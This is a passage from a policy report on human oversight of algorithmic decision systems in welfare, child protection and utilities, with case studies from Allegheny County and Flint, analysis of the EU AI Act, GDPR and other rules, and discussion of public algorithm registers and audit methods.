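EDPS picked its examples to illustrate failures, so they can't show how often oversight fails. Some other workplaces have had much better results.

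### Screeners who caught the errors

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the score for a child's risk of removal from the home is 18 or more, an investigation is "mandatory", and a screener can decline it only with a supervisor's approval.

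For some time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, usually by a small amount. Certain database queries returned zeros, so a family with a long history might appear to have none. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county began using the software.

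Screeners ordered an investigation in 66% of the cases that the software marked as mandatory. When it had marked a family's case by mistake, they still ordered one 57% of the time, a fairly small difference.

The screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families mostly agreed with the screeners, opening a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range.

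De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two main reasons why the screeners could catch wrong scores. The screeners could still hear the caller's account and open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned to do the job before the software existed. The study can't show which reason mattered more, and it counts a score as wrong only if it differs from the one the model should have produced, which is also only a prediction. Green acknowledges the result but contrasts it with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse.

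More recent evidence supports the screeners. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, they also had the option of consulting a risk score, which they did in at least 73% of those decisions.

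Children in the families with a score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams didn't simply pick the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score reminded them of the family's history and left more time to discuss what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this because leaving children's safety entirely to software was neither legal nor practical.

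These teams made the decision themselves and used the score as one piece of evidence, whereas a clerk who checks refusals starts from a finished result and has to find a reason to change it.

The teams also knew things the algorithm didn't. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together generally did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results when the AI was no better than the people and worsened them when it was better, which fits the arithmetic above.

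### Lead pipes in Flint

Flint, Michigan, shows how much damage people can do by setting aside a model that works. In April 2014 the city began drawing water from the Flint River without proper corrosion control, and lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. The city then had to replace the pipes that connected homes to the mains. The main obstacle, according to *ActiveRemediation* (2018), was that nobody knew which of them contained lead or galvanized steel. The paper describes the model that volunteer computer scientists built to find them.

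The model estimated how likely each home was to have a dangerous pipe, mostly from the home's age, value and location. In 2017, crews who generally followed it inspected 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, a success rate of 70%. These figures and most of those below come from Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019).

The city then hired a large engineering firm, AECOM, which did not use the model's predictions. The mayor, Karen Weaver, told the firm to dig in every ward and at every house on the blocks it selected. By mid-December 2018 its crews had dug at 10,531 properties and found 1,567 pipes to replace, a success rate of 15%. The city had vetoed the whole model without a good alternative to fall back on.

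Weaver had understandable reasons for digging everywhere. Residents whose neighbours got new pipes wanted to know why they hadn't, and AECOM's project manager said that people who had been through the crisis wouldn't trust a computer model's assessment that their water was safe. The digging also confirmed to thousands of families that their pipes were copper.

Some of the fall would have happened anyway. The 2017 crews had already worked in the areas with the most lead, and the city had fewer dangerous pipes than people first thought. AECOM also started late and had no handover from the previous team.

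The figures for each ward suggest that these factors don't fully explain the results. From January to August 2018, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward, where the model predicted little lead, and found it at 46. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most, they dug at only 163 homes and found it at 156. If the city had moved 500 digs from the Second Ward to the Fifth, it could have expected them to find about 400 dangerous pipes instead of 19, even using the model's more cautious estimate that 80% of homes there had them. Water Online (2019) reports that a statistical analysis submitted to a court found the 2018 method did worse than picking homes at random.

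One of the computer scientists estimated that about 5,000 to 6,100 homes still had dangerous pipes. AECOM's renewed contract appeared to include using the model again, and the city eventually reached many of those homes. The US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2025), reports that 10,529 lead and galvanized pipes were replaced. The harm came from the delay, because families with lead pipes waited while crews dug up copper ones. Weaver could have avoided most of this harm by sending crews first to the homes most likely to have dangerous pipes and promising to check everyone else's afterwards.

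### What reviewers need

People who catch errors reliably seem to have time, independent information, authority, and no reason to fear disagreeing. Few agencies provide all of these.

The most obvious limit on reviewers is time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had marked 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they focused on borderline answers or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. These were small workshops about how the work felt, but an aid office could similarly give its reviewers the refusals closest to the cut-off and those that depend on a doubtful match between two names.

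Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the software they are checking. If the officer in Telangana sees only the words "owns a car", she has nothing to check them against. A second piece of software may not help, because she would have to judge whether that was accurate too. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), on American food assistance, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers with factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

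It may also matter when reviewers see the machine's judgement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that they reach their own first. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) worked in that order and could then switch to the AI's answer. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. These low rates are encouraging, but they don't show whether the order was the reason.

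Reviewers can use the information they are given only if they still know how to interpret it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising automation erodes the skills needed to do it. If so, Allegheny's good results may not last as people who never worked without the score replace the original screeners. An agency could slow this loss of skill by having each official decide some cases every month without the software.

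The authority to override has to be usable in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Telangana probably discouraged corrections in the same way by requiring reasons and evidence only when officials overruled the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking officials for a reason whether they agree with the software or overrule it, and checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

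It also says that overriding the software should not hurt a reviewer's career, even where managers measure how many cases each person handles. The Polish clerks and the Robodebt staff show why. But an agency still has to question some reversals, because reviewers could be bribed. It should judge reviewers by whether their decisions were right, not by how often they disagreed with the software.

To estimate c and f, the agency could mix files with known answers, some correctly refused and some wrongly refused, into officials' ordinary work. If officials reverse 40 out of 100 wrong refusals and 3 out of 100 correct ones, c is about 40% and f about 3%, and the agency can work out whether the review is reducing errors or adding to them.

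## What the law requires, and which allocation systems it leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that somebody be able to oversee a high-risk system, meaning an AI system used for a purpose the Act lists or in certain regulated products. It doesn't require an agency to test its reviewers as described above. The provisions below come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's copy of the Act marked up with the changes that took effect in July 2026.

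### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the organisation that develops a system. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
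- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

If Telangana were in the EU, an official could use the power to reverse a result to restore Bismillah Bee's food card, and could use the stop button to suspend every cancellation. But the provider has to give officials these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that wording is open to dispute.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve a system's decisions before they take effect. A welfare office could let software stop a payment automatically and still comply with Article 14, provided that somebody monitored the system and could reverse the result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

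Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A welfare office, for example, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the national regulator and suspend use.

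These duties provide several parts of a working veto, including a person who holds it, information and a trigger for suspension. They don't limit how long a suspension can last or provide for outside review of an official who refuses to order one. A "safe state" may also fall short of a fallback state. A benefits system that stops all payments has halted, but the Act doesn't specify whether that is safe. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust but doesn't require them.

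The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short for a dispute about benefits. India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck ration cards that the state had cancelled under directives issued about six years earlier. An agency that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted most of the evidence long before that order.

Enforcement is fairly light for benefit systems. The provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to inspect the system before it is used. A company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities.

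Organisations also lack agreed technical standards for complying with Article 14. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Nannini, Smith and colleagues report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the standard on human oversight was still a working draft early that year. They add that the Act has no separate category for AI agents, although its definition of an AI system covers them. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. That could rule out an agent that renews food cards and gradually changes how it treats missing documents.

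### Benefits and safety components

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. For electricity, gas, heating and water, the list covers only AI intended as a "safety component" in managing and operating the supply. The Act therefore covers a benefits system because of what it decides about people, but a power system only if it has a role in physical safety.

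A safety component is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or is one whose failure endangers them. The 2026 amendments added two rules that are hard to reconcile. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation. Article 6(1b) brings back any AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. According to the preamble of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider determines a system's intended purpose. This gives a supplier a reason to describe its product as an optimiser.

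The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are meant to help organisations apply these definitions. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the guidelines interpret "safety component" narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, so one that only optimises performance, efficiency or cost doesn't count.

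The organisation using the system must also be a "critical entity", designated by its government under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same program could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company and exempt at a small municipal utility.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page with examples from the draft, shows where the Commission would draw the line:

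| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking water network | Yes |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Detection of anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown | Yes |
| Forecast of electricity demand, used to optimise the grid | No |
| Warning to a control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecast of grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes | No |

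Some of the European Commission's reasoning is weak. It accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but considers the link to harm too indirect. It excludes the outage warning partly because a false alarm doesn't cause an outage. The Commission overlooks that the software could also miss a real outage, so that the operator does nothing. Its better argument is that the warning is only one of several precautions.

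The line is also hard to apply. Another example on the same page is a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. The Commission does not class this system as high-risk, but it is hard to see how it differs from the anomaly detector in the table, which also supports human decisions.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026. The consultation on the draft closed in July, and the Commission had still not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The draft also predates the final text of Article 6(1b), so some examples may change, and the imbalance forecast seems likely to be one of them.

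### A demand forecaster, a load-shedding controller and a food-aid score

A demand forecaster is the easiest case because the draft excludes it almost explicitly. Yet a forecast can determine what people receive, for instance when it sets a district's guaranteed minimum. A lawyer could argue that Article 6(1b) applies because a forecast that is too low endangers people who depend on medical equipment. Under the Commission's current reading, this argument would probably fail if separate systems handled safety.

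A load-shedding controller is much harder to classify, and the Commission's examples don't include one. Software that cuts demand in an emergency to prevent a general blackout should count as a safety component, because its purpose is to limit harm and people could die if it failed. But deciding how much to cut is separate from deciding whom to cut, so a supplier could put the second decision in its own program. It could then describe that program as a way to keep the total cost of outages low, which sounds a lot like optimisation.

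Article 6(1b) might still cover the second program if a malfunction could cut off a hospital. But if the program takes power from the same poor district every evening because v is lower there, it is working as designed, so the rule would give the district little help.

Many controllers fall outside the Act simply because they aren't AI. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to produce an output, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. That leaves out a relay that trips at 49 hertz and a valve like Cape Town's that closes after 350 litres. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI also exclude some systems that speed up established optimisation methods, such as one that allocates satellite bandwidth. The optimiser that divided power between districts A and B might not count as AI either.

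A food-aid score is high-risk if a trained model produces it and a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never a system that profiles people. Estimating a family's poverty from its records is profiling. The score would still be high-risk if an official made the final decision, because the draft treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, as Legal 500 notes.

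Matching two names in a system like Samagra Vedika seems to be more than a preparatory task, because the match is evidence of a family's wealth and can decide the case. A supplier who claimed otherwise would have to document its reasons and register the system.

The law has gaps even for food. A charity that scores applicants for its own food parcels isn't acting for a public authority, so Annex III doesn't cover it. A ranking formula whose weights officials set by hand probably doesn't count as AI, even if they use it to turn away many families.

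### What infrastructure operators don't have to do

Even if a load-shedding controller is high-risk, its operator is exempt from three duties that a welfare office has. These exemptions were in the original Act and remain in the current text.

Article 27 requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a listed system. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if harm happens, including how to handle complaints. They must send the results to the regulator. Article 49 requires providers and public authorities to register listed systems in an EU database, most of which is public. Article 86 lets a person affected by a significant decision ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for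 the result.

| Duty | Demand forecaster | Load-shedding controller, if high-risk | Food-aid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight, stop function and logs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No | No | Yes |
| Registration | No | National level only | Public EU database |
| Explanation for the person affected | No | No | Yes |

A controller might cut supply to the same district on six evenings in a month. The Act requires the utility to have a trained overseer who can stop the software, but it doesn't require anyone to work out beforehand which districts would suffer most. Residents can't find the controller in the EU database, and Article 49 doesn't require a national register to be public. They also have no right under the Act to ask why the software chose their district.

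The people affected may never learn that software was involved. The duty to inform people applies to decisions about "natural persons", and a utility could say its decision was about a feeder. Anyone can complain to the regulator under Article 85, but it is hard to make a convincing complaint without knowing that the system exists.

The best defence of the exemptions is security, since a public list of the software that controls the grid could help an attacker. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a public database, but not to skip the impact assessment, which the utility could send to the regulator in confidence. The utility could also tell a resident why her street lost power first without revealing anything useful for an attack.

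National energy law sometimes requires more transparency. Germany's section 14a rules, for example, require network operators to publish when they limited people's devices. These rules apply whether or not the operator uses AI.

### When the duties begin

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Most were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. The European Union attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties for the uses in Annex III, including benefits and infrastructure, now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500, both dates are fixed even if the standards aren't ready.

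A listed system already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. But a system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A ministry that starts using a food-aid score in November 2027 therefore gets more than two and a half extra years to comply. A private electricity company that installs a controller in the same month might never have to comply if it doesn't change the design significantly.

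This gives suppliers an incentive to sell systems before the deadline and then avoid improving them. It would be particularly unfortunate if a utility delayed a better minimum supply for vulnerable customers because the change might bring the whole controller under the Act.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions made with simple rules as well as those made with AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to face solely automated decisions that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

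Welfare offices mostly rely on authorisation by law, so the protection depends on the laws each parliament has passed. German administrative law, for example, permits a fully automated decision only where legislation allows it and an official would have no discretion. That might allow software to apply a fixed income limit but not to judge whether a family is in hardship.

The *SCHUFA* ruling makes it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign every result. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice rejected this argument for cases where the lender draws strongly on the score. Otherwise, SCHUFA could deny having decided anything while the lender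 said it didn't know how the score worked.

The same reasoning could apply to a contractor that scores benefit claims for a ministry. Polish job centre clerks almost never changed the software's result, which looks very much like drawing strongly on it. But the Court didn't set a percentage, so it is unclear whether the reasoning would still apply if clerks overturned one result in ten.

In February 2025, the Court considered what counts as an explanation in the case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check rated the customer's finances too weak. The Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but telling a person how the result would have changed if her data had been different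 may be. For Bismillah Bee, that could have been one sentence saying she would have qualified without the car.

The ruling also requires a company that claims a trade secret to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. In the EU, an authority in Telangana's position couldn't settle the dispute simply by citing its supplier's rights.

Article 22 protects people against decisions about them as individuals, so it might cover a valve that closes on one household, even though a simple valve isn't AI. It probably doesn't cover disconnecting a feeder, which cuts power to a whole neighbourhood. A utility that limits one household's supply could rely on the exception for contracts, though the household could then ask for a human to intervene.

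The July 2026 regulation didn't amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate change that would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. An organisation could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. This would probably affect utility customers more than people on benefits, because state benefits don't usually depend on a contract. A 2025 UK Act went further and generally permits automated decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records. The person must still be told about the decision, be able to contest it, and be able to get a human to intervene.

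### Canada, the United States and the Council of Europe

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets duties according to how much harm a decision could do. A federal department answers a questionnaire, and the score places the system on one of four levels, from level I for brief, reversible effects to level IV for irreversible ones. Software may decide by itself at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The department must also publish the assessment, explain refusals and tell people how to challenge them.

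The directive covers software with hand-written rules as well as trained models, so a department couldn't avoid it by replacing a model with a formula. But the department answers the questionnaire about its own system, so an official who doesn't want to pay reviewers has a reason to give answers that keep the system at level II.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it determines access to important government services or controls safety-critical functions of the electricity grid. It requires an impact assessment for both kinds of AI, which makes it broader than the AI Act on this point.

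Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, monitoring them and training their operators. They also had to offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The previous administration's memorandum had also required agencies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. M-25-21 dropped that requirement, which weakens the right to appeal because people may not know there is anything to appeal.

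The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds only countries that ratify it, and it gives their governments a lot of freedom over how to comply. Governments must make sure that people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to contest the decision and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself, for example if a family objects to being scored at all. These people must also be able to complain to a competent authority.

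| Rule | Who reviews | When | What an affected person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A competent person chosen by the deployer | While the system is in use | A complaint to the regulator and, outside infrastructure, an explanation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A human at the organisation responsible | Usually on request, after the decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest the result |
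| Canada's directive | A federal official | Before the decision, at levels III and IV | An explanation and the existing routes of appeal |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained agency staff | During use, and after a harmful decision | Human review and an appeal, where appropriate |
| Council of Europe convention | Left to each country | Left to each country | Information to contest the decision, and a complaint |

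The North American rules cover few of the decisions discussed here, because they apply only to federal bodies. Provinces and cities are responsible for most electricity and water in Canada. In the United States, state agencies decide who receives food assistance, and most utilities are private companies or local bodies. The convention is broader, since it covers any public authority, and any company acting for one, whose AI could interfere with human rights. But a resident who wanted to challenge repeated power cuts under it would first have to show that losing electricity violated a recognised human right.

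## Public registers and audits

A resident whose street loses power six evenings in a month can't contest the outages until she knows how the software chose her street. She needs figures like those the planners set in the earlier example of districts A and B. The source code wouldn't help her much, because few people can read code, and a trained model's code doesn't show what the model has learned.

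### What to publish

| Item | In the two-district example | What an outsider could then argue |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lowest total harm | The utility should protect the worst-off instead |
| Weights | 10 in A, 4 in B | B's figure is too low because it reflects what poor people can pay |
| Guaranteed minimums | 40 units each, and the rule for when supply can't cover both | 40 units won't run a home with medical equipment |
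| Data sources | Last year's meter readings | Families who sat in the dark to save money appear to need little |
| Error rates | How far the forecast missed in each district | Forecasts for B are too low every winter |
| Record of overrides | Each change an engineer made, with the reason | Engineers often step in for A and never for B |

Each register entry needs a date and a version number so that a resident who lost power can find out which rule applied at the time. An authority should also report error rates separately for different groups, because a food-aid programme that reports only "95% accurate" could be wrongly refusing a large share of the people who speak one language.

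Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* reports that members of the public were unlikely to look up records of government algorithms themselves but wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise them on their behalf. The full register is therefore for charities, journalists and engineers. Each resident also needs a short explanation of their own case.

### Reasons for withholding information

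Grid security is a good reason to keep wiring diagrams and passwords secret, but an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that B has a weight of 4. If the order of the cuts is sensitive, the operator can publish it a month after they happen.

Privacy concerns apply mostly to the record of overrides. An entry recording that an engineer reconnected a dialysis patient on a named street would reveal that person's illness. The utility can publish totals by district and reason, leave out very small counts, and show the full entry only to the patient and an auditor.

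Agencies also fear that people will game a published rule. In Jordan, villagers registered their cars in a neighbour's name to improve their chances of cash aid, even though the weights were secret. Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming if people can guess what counts. The fear is more reasonable for signs of organised fraud, such as a pattern of false identities, than for the conditions of entitlement, which people need to know to apply.

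Of the reasons for withholding information, suppliers' trade secrets are the one an authority can control most, because it can refuse to buy a system that it is not allowed to explain. UK minister Murray (2025) states in a written answer, *Public Sector*, that suppliers must provide enough information for the government's transparency records, with exemptions for commercial sensitivities. Privacy International reports that UK officials describe their partnerships with AI companies as "collaborations" rather than procurement, which may make it less clear what a supplier must disclose. A supplier can reasonably claim a fast solution method as its own, but not the weights, because they are the authority's policy.

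Giving auditors confidential access addresses much of the remaining concern about disclosure. The auditor sees everything, agrees not to reveal it, and publishes her conclusions. China's compulsory register for private companies' algorithms works partly this way. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) report in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* that companies send regulators detailed security assessments, while the public sees only a short summary. They doubt that officials can fully verify these assessments. The public also has to trust the regulator completely, so confidential access works much better when the auditor is independent and publishes her reasons.

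### The UK register

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in and publish on a government website. It became mandatory for central government in February 2024, but Pi and colleagues explain that the requirement is a policy, not a law. Nobody outside the organisation reviews a record, and a department that publishes nothing can keep using its tool without penalty. Departments seeking approval for some kinds of spending must explain how they are meeting the requirement, but *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" will not lead to automatic rejection.

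In March 2024, Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* called for a legal duty to publish, because authorities had recorded very few of their tools. The ATRS register has since grown quickly, reaching 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Das and Guha's *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) counted 133 in mid-2026. The latest independent count, in Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, was 136 records from 73 bodies, none of which had published more than six.

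Even ministers seem unsure how many records there are. Clark told Parliament in July 2025 that there were over 70 (*Public Sector*, 2025), but four months later Murray said there were "over 36".

Departments did meet one target, which was to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified by that March, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. The target left out arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that run many public services, and any tool that a department adopted later or failed to identify. *Working in the open* therefore overstates the records' coverage when it says they give a full picture of algorithms in central government services. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages councils and other local bodies to publish records.

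The register also has little information about allocation. About half the tools on the first page of its website, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, answer questions, transcribe speech, or summarise or draft text. The others include one that helps people check whether they qualify for a home insulation and heating grant, and one that assesses fraud risk in advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In 2024, campaigners had to use freedom of information law to get the benefits department's own fairness analysis of the fraud tool, which found significant disparities between groups.

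According to a case before the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the same department has argued that the standard doesn't generally require it to publish anything that would be exempt under freedom of information law. Some exemptions are sensible, but the department should at least state in each record what it left out and why.

### The Dutch register

The Dutch register is voluntary and about 11 times as large, partly because it includes municipalities. It opened in December 2022 with 109 entries and had 291 by February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). By 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries and 513 affiliated organisations. Das and Guha counted 1,507 entries a few weeks later.

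Of the June entries, 41 described high-risk AI systems and 653 described algorithms labelled "impactful" in the register. The other 757, more than half, were in a residual category.

The Algorithm Register shows which organisations have published nothing, so a journalist knows whom to ask. Maastricht and Zwolle had joined without adding an entry, Gouda had not joined, and only two of the 25 regional public health services had published anything. This doesn't prove that these organisations are hiding algorithms, since a small organisation might not use any.

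Ministries have been slower than they promised. In December 2023, all ministries promised to have the register fully up to date in 2025, according to Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024). In a later letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government acknowledged MPs' concern about progress and promised to register only the high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. In another letter (Tweede Kamer, 2025), one ministry said it aimed to list its impactful algorithms by the end of 2026.

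The tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published 35 descriptions when it reported to the Tweede Kamer, while the customs service had published all 48 of its own. Some of the tax authority's descriptions cover a group of algorithms, so the 35 descriptions account for more than 35 algorithms. Figures like these are more informative than the size of the register because they compare what an agency has published with what it uses.

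Where no agency reports how complete a register is, an outsider can compare it with another list. Das and Guha took 168 Dutch systems from an EU-wide catalogue and could match only nine to the national register. For the UK, they matched six of 135. Names and languages differ between lists, so they may have missed some matches, but gaps this large suggest none of the lists is close to complete.

The entries also leave out much of what a claimant would need. Among the registers and inventories that Das and Guha compared, only the US federal inventory had a field for appeals, and only the French and American ones had a field for outside evaluation. On average, American agencies had filled in 55% of their inventory's fields. Das and Guha also found no risk field in the UK register, but Pi and colleagues describe its records as covering impact assessments and ways of reducing risk, so the two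 teams probably classified the questions differently.

### Courts and undisclosed methods

When an authority refuses to explain a system, people may have to sue to find out how it works. In Idaho, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for their care. A new formula sharply reduced many of these budgets, and the state wouldn't disclose it, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012 (*K.W. v. Armstrong*), and the court ordered the state to disclose the formula.

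Experts could then examine the formula. According to the union's lawyers, the state had built it from past records but had discarded about two thirds of them because of errors and gaps. In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their budgets, violating their constitutional right to due process. He also found that they got too little explanation and help to challenge a cut. In a later settlement the state agreed to develop a better method. The formula was a fairly ordinary statistical one, not AI, and its flaws came to light only because outsiders could examine it.

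System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch system, linked government records to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the court that heard the challenge to SyRI, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

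The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and didn't forbid governments from linking databases. It objected that outsiders couldn't check how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated, a particular concern because the authorities had used it in poor neighbourhoods. The state therefore lost even though nobody had shown that the model had made a mistake. This rule is much better for claimants than one that requires them to prove an error in a model they can't see.

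Court cases are slow, though. The people in Idaho waited about four years for the main ruling, and a family without money for food can't wait that long. An audit can find the same faults sooner if the auditor has the records.

### An audit step by step

Suppose an auditor is examining a year of power cuts. She could proceed like this:

1. Rerun past allocations. She gives the same version of the software the same inputs and compares the results with the logs. If they differ, the logs may be incomplete, or somebody may have changed the results by hand.
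2. Count breaches of the guaranteed minimum. She uses meter readings for this, because the software's own plan shows only what each district should have received.
3. Compare losses by group. She calculates the disparity ratio for the whole year as well as for each evening, since small differences can add up.
4. Vary the weights. She makes reasonable changes to them and reports which people would gain or lose.
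5. Rehearse the veto. On a quiet day and without much warning, she asks the responsible official to stop the software, and times how long the fallback state takes to start.
6. Publish the findings, including anything she couldn't check.
7. Check the repairs. She reruns the worst evenings on the corrected software, then returns some months later to examine new logs.

Mushkani combines several of these steps in what he calls a deliberative audit. Community groups and operators review past events together using logs and maps, and practise escalating a complaint before the system starts. The city must then approve the launch and publish a notice with its reasons, the thresholds and the fallbacks. After an incident, a review looks for causes without blaming individuals. Like the rest of his proposal, the method has had no field trial, so nobody yet knows whether residents would keep attending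 after the first year.

The whole audit depends on the first step, which an agency can easily make impossible by deleting its logs or overwriting an old version of the software. If the controller keeps learning, the agency needs to save a copy of it for every period it runs.

Logs also leave out whatever the system didn't record, such as people who never applied for food aid because they had no phone or had heard that everyone gets refused. To find them, the auditor has to go to the villages and ask.

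### Checking a sample of 3,000

A computer can compare every meter reading with the minimum, but some breaches need a person to find them. A meter may be faulty, or the records may show a food parcel that never reached the family. Auditors cannot visit a million homes, so they visit a random sample.

Suppose she checks 3,000 cases and finds no breach. If the true rate of breaches is p, the chance of this happening is

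(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

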